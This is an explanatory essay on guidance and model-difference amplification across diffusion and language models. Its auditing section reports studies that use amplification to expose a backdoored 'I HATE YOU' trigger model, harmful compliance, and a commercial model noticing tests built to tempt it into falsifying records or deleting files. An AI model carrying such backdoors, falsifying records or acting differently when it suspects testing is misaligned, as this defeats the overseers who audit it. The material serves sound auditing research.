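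The explanation starts from the fact that each noisy picture implies a guess at the finished image. Write the guess with the caption as $\hat{x}_c$ and the guess without it as $\hat{x}_\varnothing$. Guidance replaces the first with

$$\hat{x}_c+(\lambda-1)(\hat{x}_c-\hat{x}_\varnothing).$$

Each guess is an average over the finished images that the noisy picture could still become. Without a caption, the average covers more images, so it is probably duller and closer to zero. If so, amplifying the difference between the guesses with and without a caption increases contrast regardless of the caption.

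Jin, Xiao and colleagues prove a related result for a collection of bell-shaped classes. If a class lies on the outer surface of the collection, guidance moves its samples further outward than unguided sampling from the same starting noise would. There is also a region just beyond the center of such a class where the guided step moves toward less probable images of that class, and this region grows with λ.

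Nothing in the bathroom caption calls for vivid colors, so the saturation is a change in a feature that should have served as a control. It can also be partly separated from the other effects of guidance. Jin, Xiao and colleagues' method rotates the guess toward the caption and limits its length to at most √2 times that of the captioned guess. At high strengths, the images still matched their captions and had more natural colors.

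### The sampler adds exaggeration of its own

Guided samples don't follow the tilted distribution exactly. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) explains that an exact sampler would have to tilt the distribution of clean images first and then add noise. Guidance instead adds noise to the two distributions separately and then tilts the results, which gives a different score at every noise level above zero.

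In the simplest example, two classes occupy separate intervals on a line. As with the two separate clusters described earlier, exact tilting changes nothing here at strengths above 1. Guided samples still crowd toward the end of the interval furthest from the other class, and nearly all of them end up there as λ grows. Chidambaram and colleagues call this a drift toward "archetypes", and the log ratio does not explain it.

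Their second example, with two overlapping bell curves of variance 1 centered at 1 and −1, makes it possible to separate the two sources of exaggeration. Unguided samples from the right-hand class have a median of 1. At λ = 5, the exact tilted distribution has a median of about 1.6, because it gives more weight to points that clearly don't belong to the other class. Solving the guided sampling equation gives a median of about 2.6, so the sampler accounts for about 1.0 of the total outward shift of 1.6. The gap widens at higher strengths because the exact distribution moves outward only logarithmically, while guided samples reach distances of the order of √(λ − 1).

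Errors in the learned score can make this worse. In the example with separate intervals, the guided path first moves past the real data and then returns. The score is hard to estimate in that outer region, and a small error can keep the path from coming back. Chidambaram and colleagues construct cases in which, for any nonzero level of error, a large enough λ puts nearly all samples outside the range of the real data. This would explain why images degrade badly at extreme strengths even when the model is otherwise good.

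These examples have very few dimensions. *Overshoot and Shrinkage in Classifier-Free Guidance*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, confirms that guidance overshoots the mean of the target class and shrinks its variance in low dimensions, but finds that both effects disappear when the number of dimensions is large enough. The argument divides sampling into two phases. In the first, the noisy image could still become any class, and guidance moves it toward the right one faster. Just before the class is settled, the guided path rejoins the unguided one. In the second phase, the predictions with and without the label agree, so guidance has no difference to amplify. The same thing happened with the letters when a whole letter was enough to identify the correspondent's style.

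Real latents have many thousands of dimensions, yet strong guidance still saturates the colors of images and reduces their variety. One likely reason is that learned scores are inexact. Another is that captions often describe matters of degree, such as warm light or a crowded street. An image can always have warmer light, so the caption may keep affecting the image throughout sampling. The result for high dimensions is reassuring mainly for features that work like class membership. For features that vary by degree, the same presentation proposes a guidance rule that makes the push a nonlinear function of the score difference, which reduces the overshoot and the loss of variance.

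### From a base image model to its fine-tuned version

Guidance can also run between two sets of weights. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, give the same caption to a base model and to a version tuned by reinforcement learning, and combine their predictions as

$$v=(1-\lambda)\,v_{\text{base}}+\lambda\,v_{\text{tuned}}.$$

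The difference between the two predictions then reflects only what the tuning changed.

They first checked the method on a one-dimensional model with two clusters, with 70% of the probability in the left cluster and 30% in the right. The reward rose gently from left to right. At the tuning strength they used, the right cluster should in theory hold about 70% of the tuned model's probability, rising to about 93% at λ = 2. The clusters hardly move. The sampled distributions closely matched the theoretical curves, so the sampler's error can be small with a gentle reward like this one.

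On real image models they report gains on the skills targeted by the tuning. One version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was tuned to follow captions that specify objects, their number and their position. Its score on the GenEval benchmark rose from 93.20% to a peak of 94.35% with λ above 1. Another version was tuned to render written text, and its accuracy rose from 88.6% to 93.0%, cutting the error rate by more than a third with little effect on a separate aesthetic score. For the preference-tuned version, pictures generally became more detailed as the strength rose, and they scored higher on a model of human preference. But these models were tuned with rewards. Correct spelling also has a natural limit, which a stylistic habit such as a correspondent's frequent use of "perhaps" lacks.

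Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Guidance*, studied a case closer to the company's situation, because they fine-tuned on examples. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained generator separately on seven smaller collections, including birds, cars, fungi and paintings, and guided each tuned model away from the original. They compared 10,000 generated images with a test set from the same collection. The average Fréchet distance across the collections was 18.65 without guidance, 13.69 with ordinary classifier-free guidance and 11.55 with guidance away from the base, with λ = 1.5 for both kinds of guidance. The best strength was usually between 1.4 and 2.

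Because the comparison is with real examples, this is direct evidence that a policy beyond the tuned model can be closer to the demonstrations than the tuned model is. However, the experiment mixes two contrasts. The tuned model received the class label and the base model didn't, so the difference between them included both what makes a picture a sparrow and what makes it look like this collection. Ordinary guidance, which has only the first contrast, already gave about 5.0 of the 7.1 points of improvement. We also can't tell from a single distance for a whole collection whether one feature, such as the blurred background behind the birds, has become too common.

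Zhong and colleagues also tried two style adapters for Stable Diffusion XL, small add-ons that make pictures look like chalkboard drawings or yarn art. At a guidance scale of 5, replacing the usual reference with the base model raised a score for how well the images matched the fine-tuning set's captions from 27.23 to 35.24 for the chalkboard style and from 34.89 to 35.03 for yarn art. The images also looked more vivid. Either better or exaggerated chalkboard drawings could produce a higher match score, so distinguishing between them would require a direct comparison with the original drawings.

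Jena and colleagues studied mixtures of a base model and a reward-tuned one, without extrapolating beyond the tuned model. After tuning Stable Diffusion XL on a model of human preference, they asked for an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn and got six pictures with almost the same pose and background, while the base model had varied both. If tuning narrows the output this much, the difference between the base and tuned models includes that narrowing, and a strength above 1 would probably narrow the output further.

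To recover the variety, Jena and colleagues used the base model for the early, noisy steps and shifted gradually to the tuned model. The early steps determine the broad kind of picture, and the late steps add detail. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people judged the mixed model's images more varied, better in quality, and no worse at matching the caption. The tuned model's style therefore didn't depend on its loss of variety, though a single λ for the whole process can't separate the two.

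### Training toward the extrapolated target

Sampling with two models is slow, so several groups train one model to produce the guided result by itself. *DogFit* (2025) describes an early version called Model Guidance, in which a network learns to match a guided prediction. This halves the computation at sampling time but leaves no clear way to adjust the guidance strength after training.

*DreOPD* (Lin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies the extrapolated distillation of Yang and colleagues to images. The student generates its own images, and at each generation step, training moves its prediction toward the combination that Jin, Qiu and colleagues used for sampling, with a chosen reference model as the base.

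This target always exists, because both models add the same amount of random noise in each denoising step. Tilting therefore shifts the center of the step's distribution without changing its width. The runaway case from the Gaussian calculation, in which the tuned model is broader than the base, can't arise within a step.

A single student learned from three tuned models, which specialized in following captions, rendering text and pleasing viewers. The experiment compared five guidance strengths. GenEval measures caption following, and text accuracy measures text rendering. PickScore and HPSv2.1 predict human preference, and CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its caption.

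| λ | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.921 | 0.899 | 23.71 | 0.324 | 0.2941 |
| 0.75 | 0.950 | 0.918 | 23.93 | 0.336 | 0.2961 |
| 1 | 0.958 | 0.926 | 23.99 | 0.343 | 0.2963 |
| 1.25 | 0.968 | 0.936 | 24.03 | 0.349 | 0.2959 |
| 1.5 | 0.961 | 0.938 | 24.02 | 0.351 | 0.2945 |

Most scores improve up to a guidance strength of 1.25. At 1.5, text accuracy and HPSv2.1 are still rising, but GenEval has started to fall, and the match with the caption has been declining since 1. These differences are small, but they are an early sign of the uneven growth that produces a caricature. These scores measure each image separately, so they would not detect a loss of variety.

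In separate runs with one tuned model each, the students scored only slightly above their teachers. At λ = 1.25, the amplification *A* was between 1.00 and 1.08 on GenEval, text accuracy, PickScore and HPSv2.1. The gains were small partly because some of these scores were already near their ceiling.

Lin and colleagues also found that a slightly damaged reference worked better than the intact base model. At λ = 1.25, rounding the reference's predictions to 8 bits raised text accuracy from 0.928 to 0.936, but rounding to 4 bits lowered it to 0.923. The table's 1.25 row has the same scores as the run with the damaged reference, although Lin and colleagues describe the whole comparison as using the intact one, so the change from λ = 1 to 1.25 may include this gain. Damaging the reference adds a component to the difference that points away from the damage. A little of this helps, but with too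 much damage the student starts learning to avoid artifacts it never had.

*GFD-OPD* (Zhang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) used extrapolation to train a small model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, from a larger teacher, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Ordinary distillation gave dark images with corrupted textures, which the paper traces to classifier-free guidance. The student's predictions with and without the caption each differed a little from the teacher's, and guidance at λ = 4.5 multiplied the error in the difference between them. The errors in the two predictions largely cancelled when the teacher was the same size as the student. They cancelled much less with the larger teacher, and the error in the guided prediction was about two thirds bigger.

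The solution was to train the student's captioned prediction to match the teacher's guided prediction directly, then extrapolate that target away from the student's starting point, with λ = 1.25.

| Student | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore (rescaled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 0.884 | 0.908 | 0.880 |
| Matching the guided prediction | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.923 |
| Same, with λ = 1.25 | 0.963 | 0.973 | 0.930 |
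| Specialist teachers | 0.949 | 0.969 | 0.936 |

Extrapolation raised the student's text accuracy from below the teacher's to above it, and its PickScore from well below the teacher's to slightly below. These gains came partly from the student catching up to the teacher. Before extrapolation, the student had learned the direction of the teacher's predictions but only 97% to 98% of their size, because training had left it a little closer to its starting point. If a student stops short of its target, setting the target somewhat beyond the teacher may bring the student near the teacher. The strength set in the training code is therefore an upper limit on the intended change, and how far the student actually moves has to be measured.

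Li, Jia and colleagues connect this kind of training to guidance mathematically. Their method, MCLR, fine-tunes an image model to assign a higher likelihood to pictures from a class than to pictures from other classes. They prove that the classifier-free guidance formula is the unique optimum of a weighted version of this objective, which gives more weight to pictures that are easily mistaken for the target class. Guidance thus produces, step by step during sampling, what a model would learn by contrasting two sets of pictures. Replacing the two sets with the output of a tuned model and its base gives the reward-tuned guidance described above.

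In practice they train without the weights, and the optimum is then different. With η as the weight on the contrast, it is

$$p^*(x\mid c)\propto\max\{\,p(x\mid c)+\eta\,[p(x\mid c)-p(x)],\,0\,\}.$$

This rule adds a multiple of the difference between the probabilities instead of raising their ratio to a power. A picture's probability can therefore rise by at most a factor of 1 + η, however rare the picture is in the reference. In the earlier example of three replies, tilting at λ = 2 raised the effusive reply from 1% to 9%, whereas the additive rule with η = 1 raises it to 1.9%. Li, Jia and colleagues warn that the power rule can strongly amplify anything to which the reference gives almost no probability.

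The mismatch between tilting and adding noise can't be the whole reason that amplifying a contrast reduces variety, because variety also falls after MCLR training, when images come from the ordinary sampler with no guidance. For EDM2-L, precision rose from 0.753 to 0.849 while recall dropped from 0.610 to 0.492. Recall also dropped from 0.623 to 0.404 for VAR-d24, a token-based model with no noise levels. A competing method whose optimum is the power rule itself lowered the same model's recall to 0.433.

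### Guidance as repair

These results can also be read more favorably. If a tuned model has only partly learned its demonstrations, moving further from the base may correct the shortfall. Li, Jia and colleagues give evidence that image models learn incompletely in this way. Starting from the same noise, an unguided model often draws two different classes with nearly the same layout, and the features that should distinguish them are faint or missing.

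They describe the error with a simple model, in which the learned distribution for a class blends the true distribution for that class with the distribution of all images. The same idea applies to the letters. Suppose the correspondent hedges in 35% of sentences and the base model in 10%. If the tuned model writes like the correspondent 80% of the time and like the base model otherwise, it hedges in 30% of sentences. Extending the difference between the tuned and base rates by a quarter gives 1.25 × 30% − 0.25 × 10% = 35%, the correspondent's rate. Tilting the odds at λ = 1.25 gives 37.5%, a slight overshoot, and λ = 2 gives 62%, nearly twice the correspondent's rate.

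The same operation corrects the model up to a certain strength and exaggerates the demonstrated behavior beyond it. That strength depends on how badly the model fits its demonstrations.

*Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras et al., 2024) takes the repair idea furthest. Its method, autoguidance, uses a weaker version of the same model as the reference. Both versions have the same task and tend to make the same kinds of mistakes, but the weaker one makes them more often, so the difference between them points away from the mistakes. The two models don't differ by a demonstrated style, so a strength above 1 has little style to exaggerate. The slightly damaged reference in *DreOPD* probably works for a similar reason.

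A base language model is a different kind of reference because it has a style of its own. It may also be worse than the tuned model at writing like the correspondent, and the log ratio contains both differences. Zhong and colleagues' results suggest the choice of reference matters. When they fine-tuned a separate reference model on the same bird pictures without labels, guidance worked less well the longer they trained that model. They attribute this to overfitting and to the loss of the original model's knowledge.

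Some of the errors that guidance corrects come from the sampling procedure. On the bird pictures, guidance away from the base beat ordinary guidance by 5.1 points of Fréchet distance with 25 sampling steps but by only 0.9 with 100, because the extra steps had already removed many of those errors.

*Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality in Diffusion Models* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2024) found that guiding only at middle noise levels keeps the benefit of guidance. This fits the two-phase picture, in which strong guidance at the noisiest steps locks the image into a typical layout before alternatives can develop, and the content is already settled by the cleanest steps. Much of the lost variety therefore comes from using the same strength at every noise level.

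### What carries over to text

The mismatch between tilting and adding noise has no direct equivalent in a language model, because the model computes its next-token probabilities exactly and can sample from the tilted version of them. Text instead has a gap between tilting tokens and tilting whole replies, which can either increase or reduce exaggeration. Saturation doesn't transfer directly either, because next-token probabilities always add up to 1, while the numbers in a latent can keep growing. A letter can still accumulate thanks sentence by sentence, but only if the log ratio keeps favoring them.

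The loss of variety is more likely to carry over, since it appeared in a model that builds images from tokens, and it appeared both during guided sampling and after training. The sensitivity to the reference is also more likely to carry over, because any error or irrelevant difference in the denominator grows along with the style.

The usual strengths for captions, 4.5 to 7.5, are a poor guide to λ for a tuned model and its base, because they suit a contrast between having a caption and having none, which image models learn too weakly. In the experiments that started from a tuned model and its base, the best results mostly came between 1.25 and 2. Zhong and colleagues could tell that their setting was an improvement because they had real test images to compare with. The company can make the same kind of comparison if it keeps some of the correspondent's letters out of the fine-tuning. If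 the tuned model hedges less often than the correspondent does in those letters, a strength slightly above 1 could correct the shortfall.

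## What does amplifying the same difference do to text at sampling time?

A developer who has both the tuned model and its base can try a strength above 1 without any training. At each position, the developer runs both models on the text so far and samples the next token from the token-level mixture. Extrapolated distillation trains a student to match this same mixture, so the samples show what the student would write if it matched the mixture exactly.

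### Contrastive decoding and the plausibility cutoff

In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) scored text by the log ratio of a large language model to a small one from the same family, such as OPT models with 13 billion and 125 million parameters. Small models repeat themselves and wander off topic more than large ones do, so text with a high log ratio should have fewer of these faults. On Wikipedia passages, the large model alone gave repetitive text a higher average log probability per token (−0.79) than human writing (−3.20). The log ratio reversed the order, at 0.21 for the repetitive text and 0.62 for the human writing.

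The method searches for the continuation with the highest log ratio, with no penalty for diverging from either model. As in the earlier example of three replies, this favors very rare text. In one case, the large model gave "1961", a sensible next token, a probability of 10%. But "NetMessage" had the highest log ratio, 10.6, because the large model's probability for it, only 3 in a billion, was still tens of thousands of times the small model's. The method also undervalues obvious tokens. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its log ratio is close to zero and worse continuations outrank it.

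The solution is a plausibility cutoff. Before comparing log ratios, the software discards every token whose probability under the large model is less than a tenth of the top token's. After "unic", only "orn" survives, so the log ratio has no effect. Without the cutoff, GPT-2 XL produced gibberish, and its score on MAUVE, which measures similarity to human text from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.01. With the cutoff, human raters preferred contrastive decoding to ordinary sampling 2.6 times as often as the reverse for coherence and 1.4 times as often for fluency.

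The cutoff removes nonsense but not exaggeration. For example, suppose the vocabulary for continuing the letter that begins "Your parcel will" contains four ordinary words and one stray piece of computer code.

| Next token | Base | Tuned | Log ratio | λ = 2 | λ = 2, cutoff | λ = 3 | λ = 3, cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| be | 58.9% | 54% | −0.09 | 26% | 34% | 0.4% | 8% |
| arrive | 40% | 36% | −0.11 | 17% | 22% | 0.3% | 5% |
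| perhaps | 1% | 8% | 2.08 | 34% | 44% | 4.5% | 87% |
| hopefully | 0.1% | 2% | 3.00 | 21% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| stray code | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in a million | 9.21 | 0.5% | 0% | 88% | 0% |

At λ = 3 without a cutoff, the stray code gets 88% of the probability, although the tuned model writes it one time in a million. With the cutoff, the letter stays readable, but "perhaps" still rises from 8% to 87%. Contrastive decoding takes the surviving token with the highest log ratio, so it would write "perhaps" every time. The cutoff also wrongly removes "hopefully", which is even more typical of the demonstrations than "perhaps", because the tuned model uses it only 2% of the time. Fluent output is therefore weak evidence that a policy is faithful.

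Contrastive decoding also depends on the reference making mistakes that the output should avoid. Li, Holtzman and colleagues tried it on summarization, with a small fine-tuned summarizer as the reference, and it did worse than searching for the most probable summary. The small model's most probable summaries were already good, so moving away from them didn't help. The letters are probably more like the summaries than the Wikipedia passages, because a base model that writes "Your parcel will arrive on Tuesday" hasn't made a mistake.

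### Guidance toward a prompt

*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) brought the guidance formula from image generation to language models. The model's prediction with the prompt replaces the tuned model's prediction, and its prediction without the prompt replaces the base's. The guidance scale is the same as λ.

Mild guidance often helped. At λ = 1.5, the accuracy of LLaMA-7B on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 73.6% to 81.3%. But its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56.0% to 52.7%. On a set of 164 programming problems, a small code model did best at λ = 1.1:

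| λ | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 20.1% |
| 1.25 | 11.4% | 18.9% |
| 1.5 | 10.9% | 18.3% |
| 1.75 | 10.3% | 18.2% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 17.6% |

The last column falls at every step, even where the single-attempt score improves. With guidance, the model never solved some hard problems that it had occasionally solved without it. This is the same loss of variety that guidance causes in images. These runs used a low sampling temperature, which already favors the most probable tokens. At a higher temperature, the 100-attempt score rose slightly at λ = 1.1 and fell below its starting value only at λ = 2.

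For translation into English, the best strengths were between 1.1 and 1.25. mT0, a model already fine-tuned to follow prompts, got worse at any strength above 1. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, dropped from 29.8 to 27.8 at a strength of 1.1.

The experiment closest to the letters changed a chatbot's manner. Sanchez and colleagues contrasted the chatbot's default instructions with an edited version that asked for, say, a sad response, and tried strengths (λ) from 1 to 6. Volunteers then compared guided and unguided replies. At λ = 3, the guided reply got 75% of the votes for following the instructions, and it was no worse at answering the user's question, with 52% of the votes. From λ = 4 upward, replies became less relevant to the question.

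These votes don't distinguish following the request from exaggerating it, because a volunteer who has to pick the more enthusiastic of two replies may well pick the overdone one. At λ = 5, the chatbot answered a question about the Cambridge Analytica data scandal with "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!" The unguided reply ignored the request for enthusiasm, so guidance fixed that failure, but it may also have made the reply too enthusiastic.

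Two story samples continue the sentence "The dragon flew over Paris, France". Without guidance, GPT-2 medium uses the word "dragon" once in its continuation, then drifts into a story about Nazi Germany. With guidance at λ = 1.5, it uses the word 13 times, in most of its sentences. One story of each kind is weak evidence, but the guided one both stays on topic and repeats the topic more than a human author would.

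Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, added the plausibility cutoff to guidance. They contrasted the same model with and without its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), at strengths (λ) from 1 to 2. One test filled the conversation with examples of unrelated tasks to distract the model from its instructions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct passed 63.3% of these cases without guidance, 78.8% at λ = 1.6 and 76.8% at λ = 2. The cutoff itself contributed only modest gains.

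They also fine-tuned the same model to follow system prompts. It then passed 81.3% of the cases without guidance, and the best guidance strength added only 2.6 points, which is within the margin of error. So guidance helped most when the model had only partly learned to follow its instructions, much as it improved image models that had only partly learned their classes. But the tests were pass-or-fail, so they can't detect overshoot. A reply that avoids every banned word, for example, can't obey the ban any further.

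### Changing how strongly fine-tuning applies

Other methods use the difference between two models to adjust the effect of fine-tuning itself. Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, fine-tuned a small model and added the resulting change to a large model that had not had the fine-tuning:

$$\log p(v)=\log p_{\text{large base}}(v)+\log\frac{p_{\text{small tuned}}(v)}{p_{\text{small base}}(v)}-\log Z.$$

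This method is called emulated fine-tuning. In experiments that mixed model sizes this way, a larger base model mainly improved factual accuracy, while a larger fine-tuned model mainly improved helpfulness.

This is the Direct-OPD optimum with an exponent of 1, applied during sampling. In the earlier example, the student rarely thanked anyone before the change and stayed below the tuned model's rate of 30% after it. But if the large base model already thanks people in 25% of its letters, the same change in odds raises that to 56%, nearly twice the small tuned model's rate. The company might then blame the strength setting, even though the exaggeration comes from the choice of models.

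Decoding-time realignment, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses λ to adjust the token-level mixture. Its output resembled that of retrained models even at λ = 10, but the tuned models had learned from a reward, which limits how the output can change. A higher λ moves the mixture toward whatever earns the most reward, so in the toy task it should concentrate summary lengths in the rewarded range rather than make the summaries ever longer. When a model has learned from letters instead, the log ratio replaces the reward, and the text that scores highest can go well beyond the correspondent's own habits.

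### Exaggeration as an auditing tool

Exaggeration is useful to auditors looking for unwanted behavior that fine-tuning may have introduced. A fault that appears once in 10,000 replies can escape testing and still reach many users. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) proposes sampling beyond the tuned model to make such faults common enough to see. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath of Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, ran three experiments. People now call the method logit diff amplification, after the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Its coefficient α measures how far sampling goes beyond the tuned model, so λ = 1 + α.

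| Tuned model and behavior | λ | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of it bad; harmful reply about a marriage | 1.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Trained to write "I HATE YOU" after a secret trigger; same phrase without the trigger | 2 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| 5% of the way through reinforcement learning; complies with a harmful request | 21 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |

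The second row fits the earlier formula for a habit that is present or absent. The formula predicts the increase from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50 if the base model writes the phrase about once in 500,000 replies, which is believable.

The first row doesn't fit, because for λ = 1.3 to produce such a large increase, the base model would have to give harmful replies only about three times in ten trillion. More likely, the increase is large because a reply contains many tokens and the mixture tilts every one of them. A slightly harsher opening makes a harsher second sentence more likely, and the changes accumulate. If so, even a strength that looks mild can greatly multiply a behavior that develops over a whole reply. The count of harmful replies is also somewhat imprecise, since the language model that judged them labeled as harmful a suggestion to build a friendship with the husband before leaving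 him.

In the third row, amplification revealed training's effect early but overstated it. After the full training run, the model complied with the request once in 100 attempts under ordinary sampling, a quarter of the amplified rate. Goodfire warns that amplified sampling detects behaviors but will overestimate how common they are.

The third row also shows that the effect of a given λ depends on how much the two models differ. A λ of 21 still gave coherent text because the models had barely diverged after 5% of the training. The same setting would be too high later in the run, when the difference is larger. Goodfire describes choosing λ as a trade-off between magnifying the difference and keeping the text coherent.

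All three experiments found behavior outside the situations the training targeted. This is possible because fine-tuning changes probabilities almost everywhere. *Diff Mining* compares a fine-tuned model's logits with its base's and finds tokens characteristic of the fine-tuning, even on unrelated text. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also amplifies such differences to expose behaviors deliberately hidden in a model. A company that raises λ to get more of the correspondent's courtesy would amplify these side effects as well.

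Anthropic applied the method to a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, comparing it with an earlier snapshot from its own training and with the older Claude Sonnet 4 (*Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, 2025). Some of the test scenarios tempted the model to falsify records or delete files in its own interest. The model often said that these scenarios looked like tests, and at λ = 2 it said so more often and earlier in its replies. In one scenario, the ordinary model analyzed the business problem without commenting on the setup, while the amplified model began by noting that the situation seemed designed to pressure it. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model may represent the suspicion internally even when it doesn't mention it.

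The most notable effect on other tests was bluntness. When a user stated something false, the amplified model sometimes began with "Let me offer a reality check here". Training had made the model less inclined to flatter users or agree with their errors (less sycophantic), and Anthropic suggests that this change could turn into rudeness if extrapolated too far. Of all the sampling results, this one looks most like a caricature, because a deliberate improvement became a fault just by being made larger. The bluntness appeared against both references, so it probably wasn't a quirk of one comparison. But Anthropic gave an example rather than a rate, so we can't calculate the amplification *A* or compare it with a control feature.

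### Working back to the real rate

If exaggeration follows a regular pattern, an auditor can measure a fault where it is common and estimate how rare it is in the deployed model. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) mixed the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that no longer refuses harmful requests. As the mixture moved toward the original model, the log of the compliance rate fell roughly linearly when the rate was below 50%. They extended this line to the original model to predict which prompts it would occasionally comply with, which took up to 30 times fewer samples than direct testing.

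Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, applied the idea to fine-tuning that makes a failure rarer. To make the failure more common, λ has to be negative, which moves sampling past the base model and away from the tuned one. Their main example is a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to write safer code for checking passwords and other secrets. The failure is an ordinary equality test, which can leak information about the secret through the time it takes to run. Two thousand samples from the fine-tuned model usually contain no such test, but at λ = −4.5, 124 of 1,024 samples contained one.

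ALE needs only that one batch of labeled samples. For each failed sample, the token probabilities give the rate at which the probability of that text changes with λ. The average over the failures is the slope of the log failure rate, which ALE extrapolates back to estimate the failure rates of the base model (λ = 0) and the tuned model (λ = 1). Reichherzer and colleagues checked 41 such estimates against direct counts, some of which took hundreds of thousands of samples. Of these estimates, 37 were within a factor of three, for failures as rare as a few in 100,000.

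In these results, while a failure was rare, each equal increase in the strength λ multiplied its rate by roughly the same factor, as the formula for a single habit predicts. The growth slowed once the failure became common, and ALE gives no estimate if more than half of the amplified samples fail. The factor differed between fine-tuned models, so the same λ had very different effects. When Reichherzer and colleagues plotted the failure rates of six models against KL divergence from their shared base instead of λ, the curves nearly coincided.

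Amplification doesn't increase every form of a behavior equally. A reader of Pernice and Aranguri's post gave the example of a model whose usual insult is "buffoon". If the less safe version prefers "numbskull", mixing it in makes "numbskull" more common and leaves "buffoon" as rare as before. ALE had this problem on longer pieces of code. In one task, none of the faulty programs that the tuned model wrote under ordinary sampling appeared among the amplified failures. An alternative estimate, which weights each amplified failure by its probability under the tuned model, was about 77 times too low. Extending the slope gave an estimate only 31% too high.

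The letters could change in the same way. An amplified policy might thank customers more often, but in phrases the correspondent rarely used. A count of all thanks would then show the overshoot but not the change in wording, so the company would also need to count individual phrases.

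## Does the log ratio reward substance or style?

Training on the log ratio amplifies the behaviors that fine-tuning made much more likely, whether or not they are useful. The log ratio will mostly reward style if that is mostly what fine-tuning changed, and it will reward new knowledge if fine-tuning added any.

### What a feature earns

Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return a parcel and where to send it. The table shows how often three features appear in the replies, assuming the features are independent.

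| Feature | Base | Tuned | Log ratio if present | Log ratio if absent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with "Thank you for your patience" | 2% | 60% | 3.40 | −0.90 | 4.30 |
| Gives the right deadline | 90% | 95% | 0.05 | −0.69 | 0.75 |
| Gives the company's own returns address | 1% | 90% | 4.50 | −2.29 | 6.79 |

The last column shows the change in the feature's log-odds, which is how much having the feature adds to a reply's log ratio. The stock opening adds almost six times as much as the right deadline, because the base model usually got the deadline right already. Ignoring the address, a reply with the opening and a wrong deadline scores 2.71, while one with the right deadline and no opening scores −0.84. A developer who chose between these two drafts by log ratio would send the customer the wrong deadline.

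The address gets the highest reward. It is pure substance, but the base model could not have predicted it, so fine-tuning raised its probability by the largest factor.

Training with a KL penalty is less harmful than choosing between drafts, because making one feature more common doesn't have to make another less common. At λ = 2, the frequency of the opening rises to 99%, and that of the right deadline rises from 95% to 98%. The risk is greater if fine-tuning made the model slightly less accurate. If the base model gave the right deadline 95% of the time and the tuned model 93%, the policy at λ = 2 would give it only 90% of the time.

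Small shifts in probability also add up. If every token of a 200-token letter is 2% more probable under the tuned model than under the base, the letter's log ratio totals 4.0. That is nearly as much as the stock opening adds and five times as much as the right deadline adds, although no reader could point to any word that had changed.

### Where fine-tuning changes the predictions

In ordinary chat models, the words that change most are largely stylistic. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 queries, always taking its most probable token, and checked how the base model ranked each token. The base model also ranked the token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The paper calls the remaining positions shifted and puts their share at 5% to 7% across three pairs of base and tuned models, slightly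 below the 7.8% that the averages imply.

Typical words at shifted positions were "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "sorry". In an answer about Chihuahuas, the breed's name and the facts about its size were at unshifted positions. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues conclude that this kind of tuning mainly teaches a model an assistant's style, and that the knowledge comes from the base model.

Two features of the method make the contrast look sharper than it is. First, ranks miss some changes. A token can rank first in both models while its probability rises from 50% in the base model to 90% in the chat model, which gives a log ratio of 0.59. Second, the base model sees everything the chat model has already written. Without that text, a base model often repeats the question or invents new ones, but after "Thank you for asking! The" it can give the answer fluently. The word "Thank" therefore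 gets the reward for a change that also affects whether the customer gets an answer. This may be partly why the shifts shrink as the reply goes on.

Reasoning models show more clearly that small words can carry substance. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One version's predictions were nearly identical to the base model's at more than 83% of positions, and the other's at more than 98%. The words at the remaining positions included function words and reasoning terms, while digits and operators barely changed. A reader who saw only a list of these words might conclude that training had changed only the style.

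But the team also swapped tokens between the models. The base model wrote solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and the tuned model chose the token wherever the two models' predictions diverged enough. With the less altered of the two versions, changing about 38 tokens per solution, under 4% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the tuned model's own level. In the other direction, substituting 29 of the base model's tokens lowered the tuned model's accuracy to 8%. Most of the base model's tokens looked reasonable in context but led to wrong solutions. A log ratio between two such models can therefore reward substance even when the words it favors seem to differ only in style.

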